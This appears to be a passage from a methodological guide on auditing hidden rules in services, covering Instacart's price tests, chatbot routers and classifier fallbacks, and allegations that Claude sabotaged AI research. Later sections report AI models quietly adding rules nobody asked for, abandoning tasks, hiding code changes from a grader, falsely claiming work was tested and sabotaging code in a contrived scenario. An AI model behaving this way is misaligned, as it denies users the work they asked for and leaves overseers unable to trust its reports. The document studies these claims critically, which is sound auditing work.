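These searches find a trigger only if it is among the candidates. Otherwise the tester has to hope that ordinary requests set it off. If each request fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n random requests is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when p is about 3/n. So if she sees no failures, 3/n is an approximate 95% upper bound on the failure rate. After 300 clean runs, the true rate could still be 1%. The bound applies only to the kind of request she sent. A thousand clean runs of a single prompt give an upper bound of about 0.3% on that prompt's failure rate, but no bound for any other prompt.

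Suppose only 0.03% of a service's traffic meets a certain condition, which is the share at issue in the dispute over Claude and AI research. A tester would need about 10,000 random requests for a 95% chance of meeting the condition at least once, and the service may not fail when she does. If it fails on 30% of the requests that meet the condition and never fails otherwise, she would need about 33,000 requests for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

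If the service also fails for ordinary reasons, searching for the trigger with random requests is impractical. Suppose the service normally fails 19% of the time, and the condition adds 30 percentage points but is present in only 0.03% of requests. The overall failure rate then rises by 0.009 percentage points, and detecting that rise by comparison with a reference copy would take about 300 million runs of each.

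A good guess about the topic helps far more than additional runs. Suppose the condition applies to 0.03% of all requests, and all of them belong to a topic that makes up 1% of traffic. It then applies to 3% of requests on that topic, so testing about 100 of them gives a 95% chance of meeting it. Users' complaints can therefore help a tester decide where to look, even when they prove nothing. No search is certain to succeed, because outsiders provably cannot find some planted triggers by queries alone.

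## Telling random price experiments from personal pricing

People sometimes agree that a system treats customers differently but dispute how it decides who gets what. In December 2025 Instacart, a US grocery delivery company, acknowledged that customers could see different prices for the same item, from the same store, at the same time. It said it had assigned customers to prices at random. Its critics suspected that personal data played a part, which would mean that the system had hidden rules for setting prices based on facts about the shopper.

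### The simultaneous carts

The evidence came from five shopping tests that Groundwork Collaborative, a progressive think tank, ran in September 2025 with Consumer Reports and More Perfect Union, a nonprofit news organization. In each test, volunteers opened Instacart, chose the same store and filled their carts with the same 18 to 20 items at the same time. They took screenshots of the prices, bought nothing, and answered a survey about themselves. Four tests took place over video calls and one in a conference room in Washington, DC. Three of the stores were Safeways and two were Targets.

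Prices came in from 437 people, but many had missed an item or picked the wrong size, and the researchers analyzed only 193 submissions (179 from the video calls and 14 from the conference room). Groundwork Collaborative's press release, *New Report Exposes Instacart’s Hidden Price Games* (2025), mentions data from more than 400 shoppers, but the main results come from the 193 submissions. About 74% of the items had more than one price. A dozen eggs at one Safeway had five prices, from $3.99 to $4.79. When an item had several prices, the highest was on average 13% above the lowest, and the largest gap was 23%. Basket totals varied by about 7% on average.

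Some widely repeated figures come from less data than their use suggests. In *Same Cart Different Price*, a presentation to a United Nations working group, Gardner and Gedye (2026) cite the figure that 92% of shoppers paid more than the lowest price to rebut Instacart's statement that most customers see the standard price. That figure comes from a single Safeway in Seattle. At the Target in North Canton, Ohio, nearly 63% of shoppers got one of the two lowest totals, which were 38 cents apart. Even the Seattle figure doesn't contradict Instacart, because the standard price need not be the lowest. For one box of crackers at that Safeway, 62% of shoppers saw the highest price, $4.89, which may well have been the standard one. The evidence about Albertsons, Costco, Kroger and Sprouts comes from a separate check in November, in which 88 volunteers looked up two products at 15 retailers.

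At each store, shoppers fell into four to eight price groups, and everyone in a group saw the same price for every item. At the Target in Saint Paul, Minnesota, about a quarter of shoppers had the lowest total, $81.24, and 5% had the highest, $86.78. Because a shopper's group determined all 20 prices they saw, those prices amount to roughly one observation of how Instacart sorted its customers. The study's nearly 4,000 prices therefore count as about 193 observations, one per shopper.

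### What the carts establish

Because the volunteers shopped simultaneously, ordinary price changes over time can't explain the differences. A price update halfway through a session would have split shoppers into two groups, not seven. The shoppers' physical location is also an unlikely explanation, since people sitting together in the conference room test saw the same kind of variation as people spread across the country. But that test had only 14 people, and their accounts may still have listed different home addresses.

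The carts don't show how Instacart chose a shopper's group. A random test with seven versions would produce seven price groups, and so would a scheme that sorts customers into seven market segments.

In its reply, Instacart says that it randomly assigned customers to groups based on product category and store location, and that some of them temporarily saw prices slightly above or below the earlier price. It also says that neither it nor its retail partners used personal, demographic or individual behavioral data to set item prices. We can partly check this account by counting the price groups. If each category had two prices and Instacart drew a price for each category separately, three categories would produce eight combinations and five would produce 32. With 32 combinations and about 45 shoppers per online test, many shoppers would have had a unique total, but only 3% of shoppers in Saint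 Paul did. So Instacart's description fits the data only if the basket covered very few separately tested categories, which is possible.

The critics point to patents. TechSpot's *Instacart's algorithm is quietly charging people different prices for the same groceries* reports that filings from 2017 to 2025 by Instacart and Eversight, the pricing software company it bought in 2022, mention age, household size, income and purchase history, and describe grouping customers into "subpopulations". Gardner and Gedye add that Instacart obtains data from two large data brokers, Acxiom and Epsilon. Instacart says the patents use overly broad language "to preserve optionality", which is plausible, since companies often patent things they never build. The patents show that someone had thought about personal pricing and wanted the right to do it. That is a good reason to investigate, but the patents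 would exist whether or not the September 2025 tests used personal data, so they are very weak evidence about whether the tests did.

### Why a random group can look personal

A company testing prices has good reason to keep each customer in the same group throughout the test. A customer would notice if her cereal changed price on every visit, and the company couldn't learn how she responds to a steady price. A common method is to put the account number and the name of the test through a hash function, which produces a random-looking number that the company uses to assign the group. The same account always gets the same number in that test. This method uses no information about the customer's age, income or habits, yet a customer in an expensive group sees high prices every week while her neighbor sees lower ones.

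If she compares prices with friends, she may well find a pattern that arose by chance. Suppose three out of six friends pay the higher price. Any trait that exactly three of the six share, such as owning an iPhone, has a one in ten chance of matching the price split perfectly, in either direction. If they check ten unrelated traits of this kind, the chance that at least one matches is 65%.

Nobody outside Instacart knows how long its groups lasted, because the study observed each volunteer only once. This matters for the most quoted number in the dispute, an extra $1,200 a year for a household of four. Groundwork Collaborative got that number by applying the 7% variation to $17,424, Instacart's own estimate of a year's groceries. The $1,200 is roughly the gap between a family that always gets the most expensive basket and one that always gets the cheapest. If each family were instead randomly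 assigned either the low price or one 7% higher each week, most of the gap would cancel out, and the difference between two families' annual bills would have a standard deviation of only about $120. Instacart calls the $1,200 figure "completely wrong" because it extrapolates from short tests of one atypical basket to a whole year. Following the same accounts for a few weeks would have shown how much of that objection is justified.

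### The study's own test for personal pricing

To look for signs of personal pricing, the researchers compared average prices between groups of volunteers defined by age, race, gender, income and use of Instacart, and found no significant differences. They also fitted regressions that included several of these traits together, with the same result. Instacart cites the lack of evidence in its defense.

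It is a weak defense because the study could have detected only a large effect. Suppose half of shoppers are normally in the more expensive price groups, but a hidden rule raises the share to 70% for people with some trait. Detecting that 20-point gap with 80% power requires 93 people with the trait and 93 without, which is almost the entire sample. If only a fifth of the volunteers had the trait, the gap would have to be about 24 points. The regressions had even less power. They all included past Instacart use, which the researchers had not asked about in the Safeway tests, so they covered only the two Target stores. If the Target tests drew about 90 people in total, the smallest detectable gap was about 28 points.

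A rule well below these limits could still cost people money. If the expensive basket costs 7% more, raising someone's chance of getting it from 50% to 60% increases her average bill by about 0.7%, or roughly $120 a year for the household in the $1,200 estimate.

The volunteers were also unlikely to receive some kinds of personal pricing. Those without an Instacart account created one for the test, and a new account has no purchase history for a pricing rule to use. The survey also covered only a few traits, while a letter to the company from the House Oversight Committee (2026) lists geolocation, browsing history, device type, battery life and mouse clicks among the data that such pricing can draw on.

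### The missing test

A better test would assign the traits at random, as AdFisher did with gender. The tester would open several hundred accounts and toss a coin for each trait of each account: a man's or a woman's name, an address in a richer or a poorer neighborhood near the same store, a phone or a laptop, a month of buying premium or budget brands. She would then fill the same cart from every account at the same moment and record each account's price group.

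She would test each trait for an association with a permutation test, reshuffling the trait's labels only among accounts at the same store. With seven groups, a chi-squared statistic can detect any kind of association. If she suspects that a trait raises prices, she can gain power by deciding in advance to compare the share of accounts in the more expensive groups. Detecting a difference between 60% and 50% takes 387 accounts on each side of the comparison, and the same 774 accounts can be used to test every trait. A study of volunteers' existing traits would need at least as many complete submissions. Only 44% of September's submissions were usable, so she would have to recruit about 1,750 people.

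Data brokers have no records on invented customers, so the tester needs real people to detect a rule that depends on a broker's file. She could ask volunteers to open a second account under their own name and address, but with a different email and device, and fill the same cart from both accounts at once. If Instacart assigns each account to a group at random, a volunteer's two accounts will often be in different groups, though some will match by chance. With the four prices that Seattle shoppers saw for the crackers, two independent draws would match about 45% of the time. Among 30 volunteers, she would expect about 13 matches if the assignment depends on the account, and close to 30 if it depends on the person.

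Neither repeat visits nor second accounts can settle the question without the randomly assigned traits:

| How the service chooses the group | Same account, a week later | Second account, same person | Randomly assigned traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random on each visit | Often different | Often different | No association |
| At random for each account | Same | Often different | No association |
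| At random for each household | Same | Same | No association |
| By age, income or similar traits | Same | Same | Association |
| By purchase history | Usually the same | Often different | Association, if history is one of the traits |

A tester can't distinguish prices assigned randomly to each household from pricing by income until they vary the income. Prices assigned randomly to each account are also hard to distinguish from pricing by purchase history, because a new second account lacks the first one's history.

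Auditors had found such random groups before. In 2014 Hannák and colleagues checked 16 shopping and travel sites, comparing what real users saw with what fresh browsers saw at the same moment. They found that Expedia and Hotels.com used a cookie to assign visitors to groups at random, and steered some groups toward more expensive hotels. A visitor who deleted her cookies could end up in another group, which is the same idea as opening a second account. The following year, Chen, Mislove and Wilson studied Uber's surge prices, which rise with demand, by running 43 copies of its app side by side. Sometimes one copy briefly showed a different price from those nearby. Since the researchers controlled all the copies, they could rule out the customer's traits as the cause. Uber traced the problem to a bug that sent some users out-of-date prices.

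### After the price tests ended

Nobody can now run the missing test on the pricing system the volunteers saw, because Instacart ended all item price tests on December 22, 2025, less than two weeks after the study came out. The company promised that two families buying the same items from the same store at the same time would see the same prices.

Regulators can still ask for the records, and several have. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had reportedly opened an investigation by then, and in January 2026 New York's attorney general requested information under a state law on disclosing the use of personal data in pricing, according to Consumer Reports' *Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers*. In March the House Oversight Committee asked for internal documents on how consumer data influences price differences. On October 28 the FTC (2026) opened a broader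 inquiry into personalized pricing and sent orders to nine companies. *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"* (James, 2026) reports that Instacart is one of them and that each company has 45 days to respond.

None of this appears to have produced a public finding on how Instacart assigned its groups. An August letter from the House Energy and Commerce Democrats (2026) describes the tests as randomized but presents no new evidence for this. Instacart agreed in December 2025 to refund $60 million to customers, but that was in a separate FTC case about delivery fees and subscriptions, not group assignment, and the company denied wrongdoing, according to Fortune's *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay* (2025).

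Examining the code that assigned the groups, and its logs, would probably answer the question faster than comparing any number of shopping carts. Internal documents could also show what Instacart and its retailers did with the results, which an audit of prices cannot. A company can assign prices entirely at random and then study which kinds of customers kept buying at the higher ones. Prices during the test would not be associated with any trait, even if the company ran it to prepare for personal pricing later.

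The dispute could also recur over discounts, which Instacart still lets retailers and brands test on its customers. The company told the researchers that brands advertising on its platform may use behavioral data to decide on discounts and promotional offers. In September, some volunteers saw different "original" prices beside the same sale price, such as $5.29 or $5.59 for ketchup that cost everyone $4.99. A tester who repeats the experiment should record the crossed-out price, any coupons and the amount due.

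## Identifying the mechanism behind a confirmed difference

Confirming that a chatbot gives worse answers to requests containing a certain trigger doesn't show which part of the service is responsible. A router may be sending those requests to a weaker model, or a filter may be changing the requests or the answers. The cause could also be the system prompt (standing instructions the provider adds to every conversation), an experiment on some accounts, or something the model learned in training. An outsider can often narrow down the cause because these mechanisms tend to leave different signs.

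### Signs of each mechanism

| Mechanism | Model name in the response | Speed and token counts | Which requests change | On a self-hosted copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Router | Changes, if reported truthfully | Often change | Those past a threshold, or a random share | Effect disappears |
| Filter | Stays the same | Extra input tokens, or answers cut short | Those past a threshold | Effect disappears |
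| System prompt | Stays the same | Extra input tokens on every request | Those in one app | Effect disappears |
| Experiment group | May change | May change | Those from some accounts | Effect disappears |
| Training | Stays the same | Change only if the answers do | Often a gradual shift | Effect remains |

The most informative test is to run the model on the tester's own computer with no system prompt. If DeepSeek-R1 still refuses to write code for Falun Gong there, the refusals come from training. This test requires the model's weights, so she can't run it on Claude or GPT.

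To check for a router, she can send the triggering requests directly to the weaker model she suspects and compare its answers with the system's. Benchmark scores can also reveal a router. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have the same weights, but Fable 5 has extra safeguards that pass some requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for both models reports that Fable 5 scores about as well as Mythos 5 where the safeguards don't trigger and about as well as Opus 4.8 where they do.

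Many filters use a classifier, a smaller model that scores each request, and act when the score passes a cutoff. To look for a cutoff, the tester could write ten versions of a request, from harmless to clearly sensitive, and send each one 50 times. If the share of odd answers jumps from 5% to 95% between two neighboring versions, a classifier is the likely cause. A steady climb better fits behavior learned in training, although a model can also learn a sharp rule.

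The cutoff can move while the main model stays the same. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a retrained classifier that cut biology-related switches to a weaker model by about 85% in the company's tests. An outside monitor would have seen answers on one topic change suddenly while the rest stayed the same, which would be an unusual result of retraining the main model.

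Some filters weaken an answer without blocking it, for example by rewriting the prompt, so the reported model name doesn't change. The first version of Fable 5's system card described hidden limits of this kind on AI research (quoted in Willison, 2026). Anthropic soon agreed to make them visible (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*).

A company's system prompt usually applies in its app but not in its API, which developers use to build on the model. Anthropic (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 1,350 pairs of political requests. The model acknowledged other points of view 41.4% of the time through the API with no added instructions, and 60.2% of the time on claude.ai, where the system prompt asks for even-handedness. If an effect disappears when the tester moves from the app to the API, the system prompt is a likely cause, though the app may differ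 in other ways.

An experiment group can't by itself make the answers depend on the request, but it can determine which accounts get a new router or filter. The tester should therefore repeat her comparison on several accounts. If only some show the effect, the cause may be an experiment or a deliberate policy of treating customers differently. Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, approved security professionals get fewer blocks than other customers. *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, also from Anthropic, mentions "account trust signals" as one factor in Anthropic's efforts to block fewer legitimate requests.

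### Fallbacks that companies have disclosed

A fallback model answers when a safeguard stops the first model from doing so. Fable 5, released in June 2026, has classifiers that flag requests involving cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts to extract its reasoning, and a narrow range of work on building advanced language models. At launch, Anthropic's apps automatically sent flagged requests to Opus 4.8. Flagged biology requests now go to Opus 5, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. The app notifies the user and labels the answer with the model that wrote it. The conversation then stays on Opus unless the user switches back, so one sensitive question can affect all later answers.

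The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results and its memory of earlier chats. So two people who type the same question can get answers from different models if one of them has attached a virology paper.

Users can turn off automatic switching, and a flagged request then pauses the conversation instead. If the answers are still worse with switching off and nothing pauses, this fallback is not the cause.

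Developers who use Fable 5 through the API get no fallback unless they set one up. By default, the service blocks a flagged request and returns a reason. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) explains that a classifier block looks like a refusal by the model itself, except that it usually carries a category such as "cyber" or "bio".

If a developer sets up a fallback, the response includes the name of the model that answered. A separate marker shows where the switch happened, but it is missing when a later request in the same conversation goes straight to Opus. Bricken and colleagues therefore recommend checking the usage record, which lists how many tokens each model used. They also warn that statistics based on the model a developer requested will be wrong whenever a different one answered. The developer's customers will learn about the switch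 only if the developer tells them.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5.5* (2026) announced the first Sonnet model to launch with cybersecurity fallbacks. *Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 5.5 with the cyber limits* (Constantin, 2026) reports that higher-risk requests visibly fall back to Sonnet 5. The difference in ability can be large. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test, Sonnet 5.5 scores 70.6% and Sonnet 5 scores 10.3%.

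In early September 2025, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that ChatGPT would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had chosen. By the end of the month it was testing this, and GPT-4o users had reacted strongly. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, described a broader trigger, "sensitive and emotional topics". He said that the system switches models for single messages and that ChatGPT names the active model when asked. According to The Decoder, the switch was obvious only to users who asked, and some users had identified a variant called "gpt-5-chat-safety".

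A user may also be unable to select the other model for comparison. OpenAI's *Model release notes* mention that enterprise customers can have automatic routing default to GPT-5.4 mini, which does not appear in the model menu.

### A mixture of two models

Suppose a router sends 70% of a service's requests to a model that is right 90% of the time and 30% to a model that is right 60% of the time. The service is then right 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 81% of the time. Whether an evaluator can detect the second model from right and wrong answers depends on how the router chooses which requests to send it.

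If the router always sends the same prompts to the weaker model, repeated runs will separate those prompts from the rest. With 20 runs per prompt, the prompts that go to the stronger model get 18 right answers on average, and the others get 12. If the tester attributes every prompt with 15 or fewer right answers to the weaker model, she will misclassify about 5% of all prompts. A single model with 81% accuracy on every prompt would produce one cluster of scores around 16.

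Real prompts vary in difficulty, so a single model could also do well on some and badly on others. Two clusters are much better evidence of a router if something unrelated to difficulty, such as the reported model name or the number of tokens in a fixed piece of text, divides the prompts the same way.

If the router instead sends a random 30% of calls to the weaker model, every run has an 81% chance of being right, the same as with a single model of that accuracy. As in the earlier case of requests going to one of two servers at random, we can't distinguish the router from the single model by right and wrong answers, however many we collect.

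The tester then needs a second measurement from each call. Suppose the stronger model uses bullet points in 80% of its answers and the weaker one in 20%. Answers with bullet points will be right 87% of the time and those without them 71% of the time, even if every call has the same prompt. This accuracy gap is only a clue, because a single model might also be more accurate when it organizes its answer. Response speeds that fall into two groups would be another clue, though a provider that runs one model on two kinds of chips could produce the same pattern.

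She could also put 20 questions in each request. If the router chooses once per request, one model answers all 20, and the scores again cluster around 18 and 12. A single model would usually score around 16, unless its answers within a request tend to be right or wrong together.

### Asking the model

Users often ask the chatbot why an answer was bad and post its explanation as evidence. But routers and filters operate outside the model, which normally has no record of what they did. The model can still write a plausible explanation based on the conversation. The model that explains may also not be the one that gave the bad answer. When a service routes each message separately, as ChatGPT did, a sensitive message may go to one model and the follow-up question "Which model are you?" to another.

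Models often admit what they have done when the evidence is in front of them. Anthropic took records of training sessions in which Claude had changed code and hidden the changes from an automated grader, and asked several Claude models to summarize the work. Sonnet 5.5 mentioned the hidden changes 96.2% of the time.

This shows how often the model confesses when it has something to confess. To judge a confession, we also need to know how often the model confesses falsely. Suppose a hidden rule affects 1% of sessions, and the model admits to it in 96% of those but also in 5% of the others, because suspicious users press it for an admission. Out of 10,000 sessions, 96 will produce true confessions and 495 will produce false ones, so only 16% of confessions will be true.

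Fable 5's system card gives more reason for caution because it describes a case in which the model said it had tested its work end to end when it had not. When Anthropic studied Mythos 5's welfare, that model repeatedly asked the company to check its self-reports against evidence of its internal states.

A confession can still suggest what to test. If a chatbot quotes the same unusual instruction word for word in many fresh sessions, it may well have a system prompt that contains it, since invented instructions would probably vary. The tester can then check whether the chatbot's behavior matches the instruction.

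### Intent and the records that could show it

A tester who correctly identifies the mechanism still won't know why it is there. At launch, Fable 5 passed almost all biology questions to a weaker model, including harmless ones about everyday health. A tester comparing biology questions with others would have found worse answers to the biology questions, but she would have found the same thing if Anthropic had wanted to save money or had tuned its classifier badly. Anthropic says it deliberately started with a very broad classifier because misuse in biology could be catastrophic. That is plausible, but the evidence for it is the company's own account, not something an outsider could measure.

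In other cases, saving money is a realistic alternative explanation. SUN MEDIA's *AI模型名實不符引關注 恐衝擊服務合約及法律證據* (2026) reports that a router from Cursor, a coding software company, chooses a model based on each query's context, complexity and subject. The router reportedly saved early users 30% to 50%.

The provider's logs could show what happened to a disputed request if they recorded which model answered, the classifier's scores, the version of the system prompt and the account's experiment groups. Configuration records could show when the provider introduced a rule and which users it covered. The best evidence of intent would be what employees wrote to each other when they proposed and approved the rule.

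System cards, in which developers describe a model's tests and safeguards, are public and often give the reason for a rule. The card for Fable 5 lists the topics that trigger a fallback, but not the exact cutoff, so a tester can't use it to predict what will happen to a borderline request. Developers also revise these documents. Anthropic changed its description of one of Fable 5's safeguards two days after publishing the card, so a dated copy is worth saving.

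A signed statement with each answer would let outsiders check the model's identity without access to the logs. SUN MEDIA describes a proposal for hardware-certified statements that would identify the model and its numerical precision and include hashes of its weights and system prompt. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it almost certainly changes if the file changes. These statements would reveal a substituted model, a quantized version or a silent update. They would also show that two users had different system prompts, but not what the prompts contained. Like a comparison with a reference copy, they would not reveal a rule learned in training.

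## Testing the claim that Claude does worse work on AI research

Users who accused Claude of sabotaging AI research in November 2026 had a precedent. For about two days in June, Anthropic had deliberately weakened some of Claude's answers on this subject without telling the recipients.

### The hidden safeguard of June 2026

Anthropic announced the practice in the system card for Claude Fable 5. The passage that Willison quotes says new measures would "limit Claude's effectiveness for requests targeting frontier LLM development", such as requests about pretraining pipelines, infrastructure for training on many machines, and AI chip design. According to *刚刚，A社否认“投毒AI研究* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网, the methods included hidden prompts and steering vectors, which are numbers added to a model's internal calculations to push its behavior in a chosen direction.

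Anthropic's stated reason, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, was that Claude might speed up other developers whose systems were just as risky but had weaker safeguards. The company's terms already banned customers from using Claude to build competing models.

Readers soon found the passage on page 13 of the system card. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that the AI researcher Nathan Lambert called it "appalling" and Dean Ball, a former Trump White House adviser, called it "shockingly hostile". Anthropic reversed the policy on June 10. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (2026) quotes the company's apology: "We made the wrong tradeoff". According to the change log in Anthropic's revised system card, the safeguard now triggers a fallback to an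 Opus model, as the safeguards for other sensitive subjects do.

A user who read page 13 in those two days knew that a rule existed, but couldn't tell whether it had affected her own answers. If the safeguard had cut the success rate on affected tasks from 70% to 50%, a tester could have detected the drop with 80% power using about 93 runs per arm. But the tester would have had to know which subject to ask about, since random requests would hardly ever have met a condition that applies to 0.03% of traffic.

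The June episode makes a hidden rule more plausible than at a company with no such history, but it isn't evidence about the models people were using in November.

### The complaints of November 2026

On November 24, Pietro Schirano, a startup founder who had done contract work for Anthropic, wrote that Claude models used for AI research "will try to sabotage the work at every stage". He also released a "DoNotSabotage" skill, a set of instructions that sends research to other companies' models. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic否认Claude受过破坏工作训练* (2026), which relays TechCrunch's November 28 report, Schirano said Claude admits its mistakes when confronted but does not explain them.

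Drew Breunig, the founder of Cmpnd, replied that questioning a model proves nothing, because after a long and disappointing session it will almost always apologize, even for a good decision. Claude's admissions to Schirano are therefore weak evidence.

Two days later a user called Astropulse reported a replication in a post that drew 1.2 million views. The post showed training curves from work done by Claude and by Google's Gemini Neon. These curves track how a model's error, or loss, falls as it trains. They are better evidence than a confession because other people can inspect them, but a gap between two AI systems shows only that one did better on that job. To suggest that Claude was holding back, Astropulse would also have to show that Claude matches Gemini Neon on comparable work unrelated to AI. Training results also vary by chance. In a later experiment with nanoGPT, a small program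 for training language models, correct copies of one script reached losses from 1.361 to 1.511.

Jake Kozloski, the chief executive of the dating startup Keeper.AI, published logs from Claude and from the company's Slack. He said that Claude had quietly added rules to a model of attraction so that it ignored users' stated preferences about skin color, and had deliberately broken a model that estimated IQ. The logs appear to show Claude obstructing an engineer who wanted to let users match by race and skin color. This is the most detailed evidence of the three, and a single incident can be established without statistics. But the obvious trigger is race rather than AI research. A tester could ask Claude to build the same matching feature many times, half the time for skin color and half for hair color, and count how often it adds rules nobody asked for in each half.

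### Anthropic's denial and the other explanations

Edwin Arbus, who works in communications at Anthropic, denied that the company had trained Claude to sabotage work. According to 凤凰网, he said that Claude sometimes makes mistakes that other agents may catch, and that some critics were relying on outdated system cards.

Arbus attributed some of the other complaints to overcaution, in which Claude becomes too attached to rules it made up during a long task. Anthropic had seen this in other models too, including Opus 5, and not only in machine learning work. Kozloski's logs could also reflect an agent making unrequested changes that it considers improvements. Such changes can do as much damage as sabotage, especially if the agent doesn't mention them.

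The denial included a concession that Anthropic had limited some of Fable 5.2's research skills in training, choosing those that could most directly speed up AI development. 虎嗅网 reports that the company held these skills at the level of the older Opus 5.5. According to Arbus, this makes the model less capable but does not secretly sabotage anyone's work.

Tim Sweeney, the head of the games company Epic, rejected the distinction. In a reply described in *Claude-Sabotage* (Cornelißen, 2026), he argued that a company commits sabotage if it silently makes a model worse at tasks that compete with its own business, while an open refusal is different, though still not good. This is partly a dispute about words. Anthropic disclosed the limit on Fable 5.2, but a limit learned in training doesn't come with a notice on each answer, as a fallback can. Whatever we call the limit, a customer needs to know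 how much worse the work is, and whether the model is doing the best work it can or withholding better work.

Agents also give up on tasks. Kowalski (2026), in *Anthropic Denies Claude Sabotages Work*, reports from the system card that Claude Mythos 5.2 quit without running an experiment in 63% of research tests. If ordinary research sessions are similar, many users will have seen Claude abandon a project. The figure would be evidence that Claude treats AI research differently only if Claude gave up less often on equally hard work in other fields.

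### Du's framing experiment

Until late November, the evidence was mainly screenshots and individual reports. Then Xinya Du published *Does Task Framing Change How Claude Code Works?* (2026), which tested Claude Code running Opus 5.5. The tasks stayed the same, and only the description of what would happen to the code changed. The plain version had no description, a second version described the code as future training data for a new language model, and the full version added that no human would review the output. The November version of the study covered 295 sessions.

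Most of the work came from KernelBench, a benchmark in which the agent speeds up parts of a neural network by writing its own programs for a graphics chip. Zafar (2026) points out in *Don't ask your coding agent if it worked* that nothing Claude said about its work affected the score. A session succeeded only if the program compiled, gave correct results on new random inputs and ran faster than the original.

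In the first run, on eight network architectures, the success rate was 0.92 with the plain version and 0.69 with the full framing, a relative fall of 25%. Du then repeated the experiment on 36 other architectures, and the gap shrank to 7%, with a 95% confidence interval from 25% worse to 11% better. That interval includes no effect and, just barely, an effect as large as the first one. The second version also did worse than the full framing in this run, which is odd if each added statement gives Claude more reason to hold back.

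Early effects often shrink like this, but here the time limit offers a more specific explanation. Sessions with the full framing took longer, and 39% of them hit the 20-minute limit in the first run, compared with 5% of plain sessions. If Claude succeeded in 95% of the sessions it finished and 28% of those that were cut off, regardless of framing, the overall success rates would be 92% for plain sessions and 69% for those with the full framing, which match the observed rates. The 28% is a guess chosen to fit, but some interrupted work was clearly good, since five of seven interrupted sessions that had saved a program passed.

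The other task was to find a bug that Du had planted in a nanoGPT training script. Claude found the fix in all 81 sessions. With the full framing it took 5.7 turns on average instead of 4.8, or 19% more, but the median session still lasted about a minute and a half.

By December 4, Du had extended the study to 855 sessions and raised the KernelBench limit to 60 minutes. Zafar reports that about nine in ten programs then passed under every framing. Sessions that mentioned training data and no review still took 25% longer and 22% more turns than plain ones. Du also added a fourth framing, in which the code would become training data but a staff engineer would review every line and sign off by name. Those sessions were slightly shorter than the plain ones, though the difference was not significant. Since both framings mention training data, the extra work looks more like a reaction to the lack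 of review than to AI development, perhaps because Claude checks its work more carefully when it expects no one else to review it.

This is fairly good evidence against a large loss of quality in Opus 5.5 on these tasks, though it comes from the same researcher as the first result, so it is not an independent replication. The tests could also have missed a small loss. Of the 855 sessions, 162 were nanoGPT repairs, which leaves at most 693 for KernelBench, or about 173 per framing. If the sessions were independent, the 95% confidence interval for a gap between two framings would be about 6 points either way.

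### Why the result does not settle the dispute

Both tasks are AI work even in the plain version. If Claude did worse on everything that looked like machine learning, it would do worse under all the framings, and comparing them would not reveal the problem. Du's experiment tests whether Claude responds to statements about the use of its code, so it does not address Schirano's complaint, which was about the kind of work.

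The experiment also left out Fable 5.2, the model whose research skills Anthropic says it limited. Cornelißen notes that even Opus 5.5 has a safeguard that visibly switches to Opus 5 when asked to write programs for certain AI chips, so a tester should record which model answered each request.

The nanoGPT task was too easy to reveal much about quality. Even in the extended study, Claude fixed the bug in all 162 sessions, so the pass rate could not show whether it did better under one framing than another. The passing range was also wide. A repair passed if the retrained model's loss was between 1.361 and 1.511, so a subtle flaw that raised the loss from 1.46 to 1.50 would still have passed. In the November data, the loss stayed at 1.461 under every framing, which makes such a flaw unlikely there.

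Claude may also have recognized that it was being tested. In the first KernelBench run, the checking script contained comments about the purpose of the study. The script was the same in every arm, but an agent that read these comments might have behaved differently if it also saw an unusual statement about human review. The framings are also a little strange, because few real users tell an agent that nobody will check its work.

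No arm tested whether an equally long statement about something else would have the same effect, and no task was unrelated to AI. A commenter on the forum Hacker News asked whether Claude also takes more steps on ordinary tasks when told that nobody will review them. It might, because an agent's effort changes easily. In *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, Trivedi and Schmitt (2026) gave Claude Code 33 tasks in pairs of code repositories that did the same thing but differed in how tidy the code was. The pass rate did not change over 660 trials, but in the tidier code Claude used 7% to 8% fewer tokens and returned to files 34% less often. Untidy code is not a plausible trigger for sabotage, yet it changed how much work Claude did, so a 20% change in the number of steps is weak evidence of a rule about AI research.

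*When does Claude sabotage code?*, an earlier test of Claude Sonnet 4, came closer to measuring motive. The model frequently sabotaged code in a contrived scenario that set its goals against the company's. In more realistic settings, where it had only subtle information about the company, its code quality did not correlate with how much it liked the company. So a Claude model can sabotage code, but an artificial scenario can greatly exaggerate how often it does.

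### An experiment that would decide the matter

A decisive experiment has to separate two possibilities that look alike to a user. Fable 5.2 may lack some research skills because of its training, or it may have the skills but not use them when the work is for AI development. In the first case, it should do worse on tasks that need those skills, whatever their stated purpose. In the second, it should do worse on the same code when the stated purpose is AI development than when it is something else.

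To test for the second, the experimenter needs about 150 programming tasks that could plausibly belong to either an AI project or a neutral one. A program that multiplies matrices can serve a language model or a weather forecast, and the same network can learn to predict text or DNA sequences. She writes descriptions of 20 AI purposes and 20 neutral ones, similar in length and detail. The instructions, file names and sample data should all reflect the purpose, because a hidden rule might respond to any of them. Some AI purposes should describe training on thousands of chips, since a rule about frontier development might ignore small projects. The 20 neutral purposes serve as neutral edits.

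Each task gets eight fresh sessions with memory off, four with an AI purpose and four with a neutral one, in shuffled order. That makes 1,200 sessions per model. Fable 5.2 is the most important model to test. Testing Opus 5.5 would show whether any effect is new, and testing Gemini Neon would show whether it is specific to Claude.

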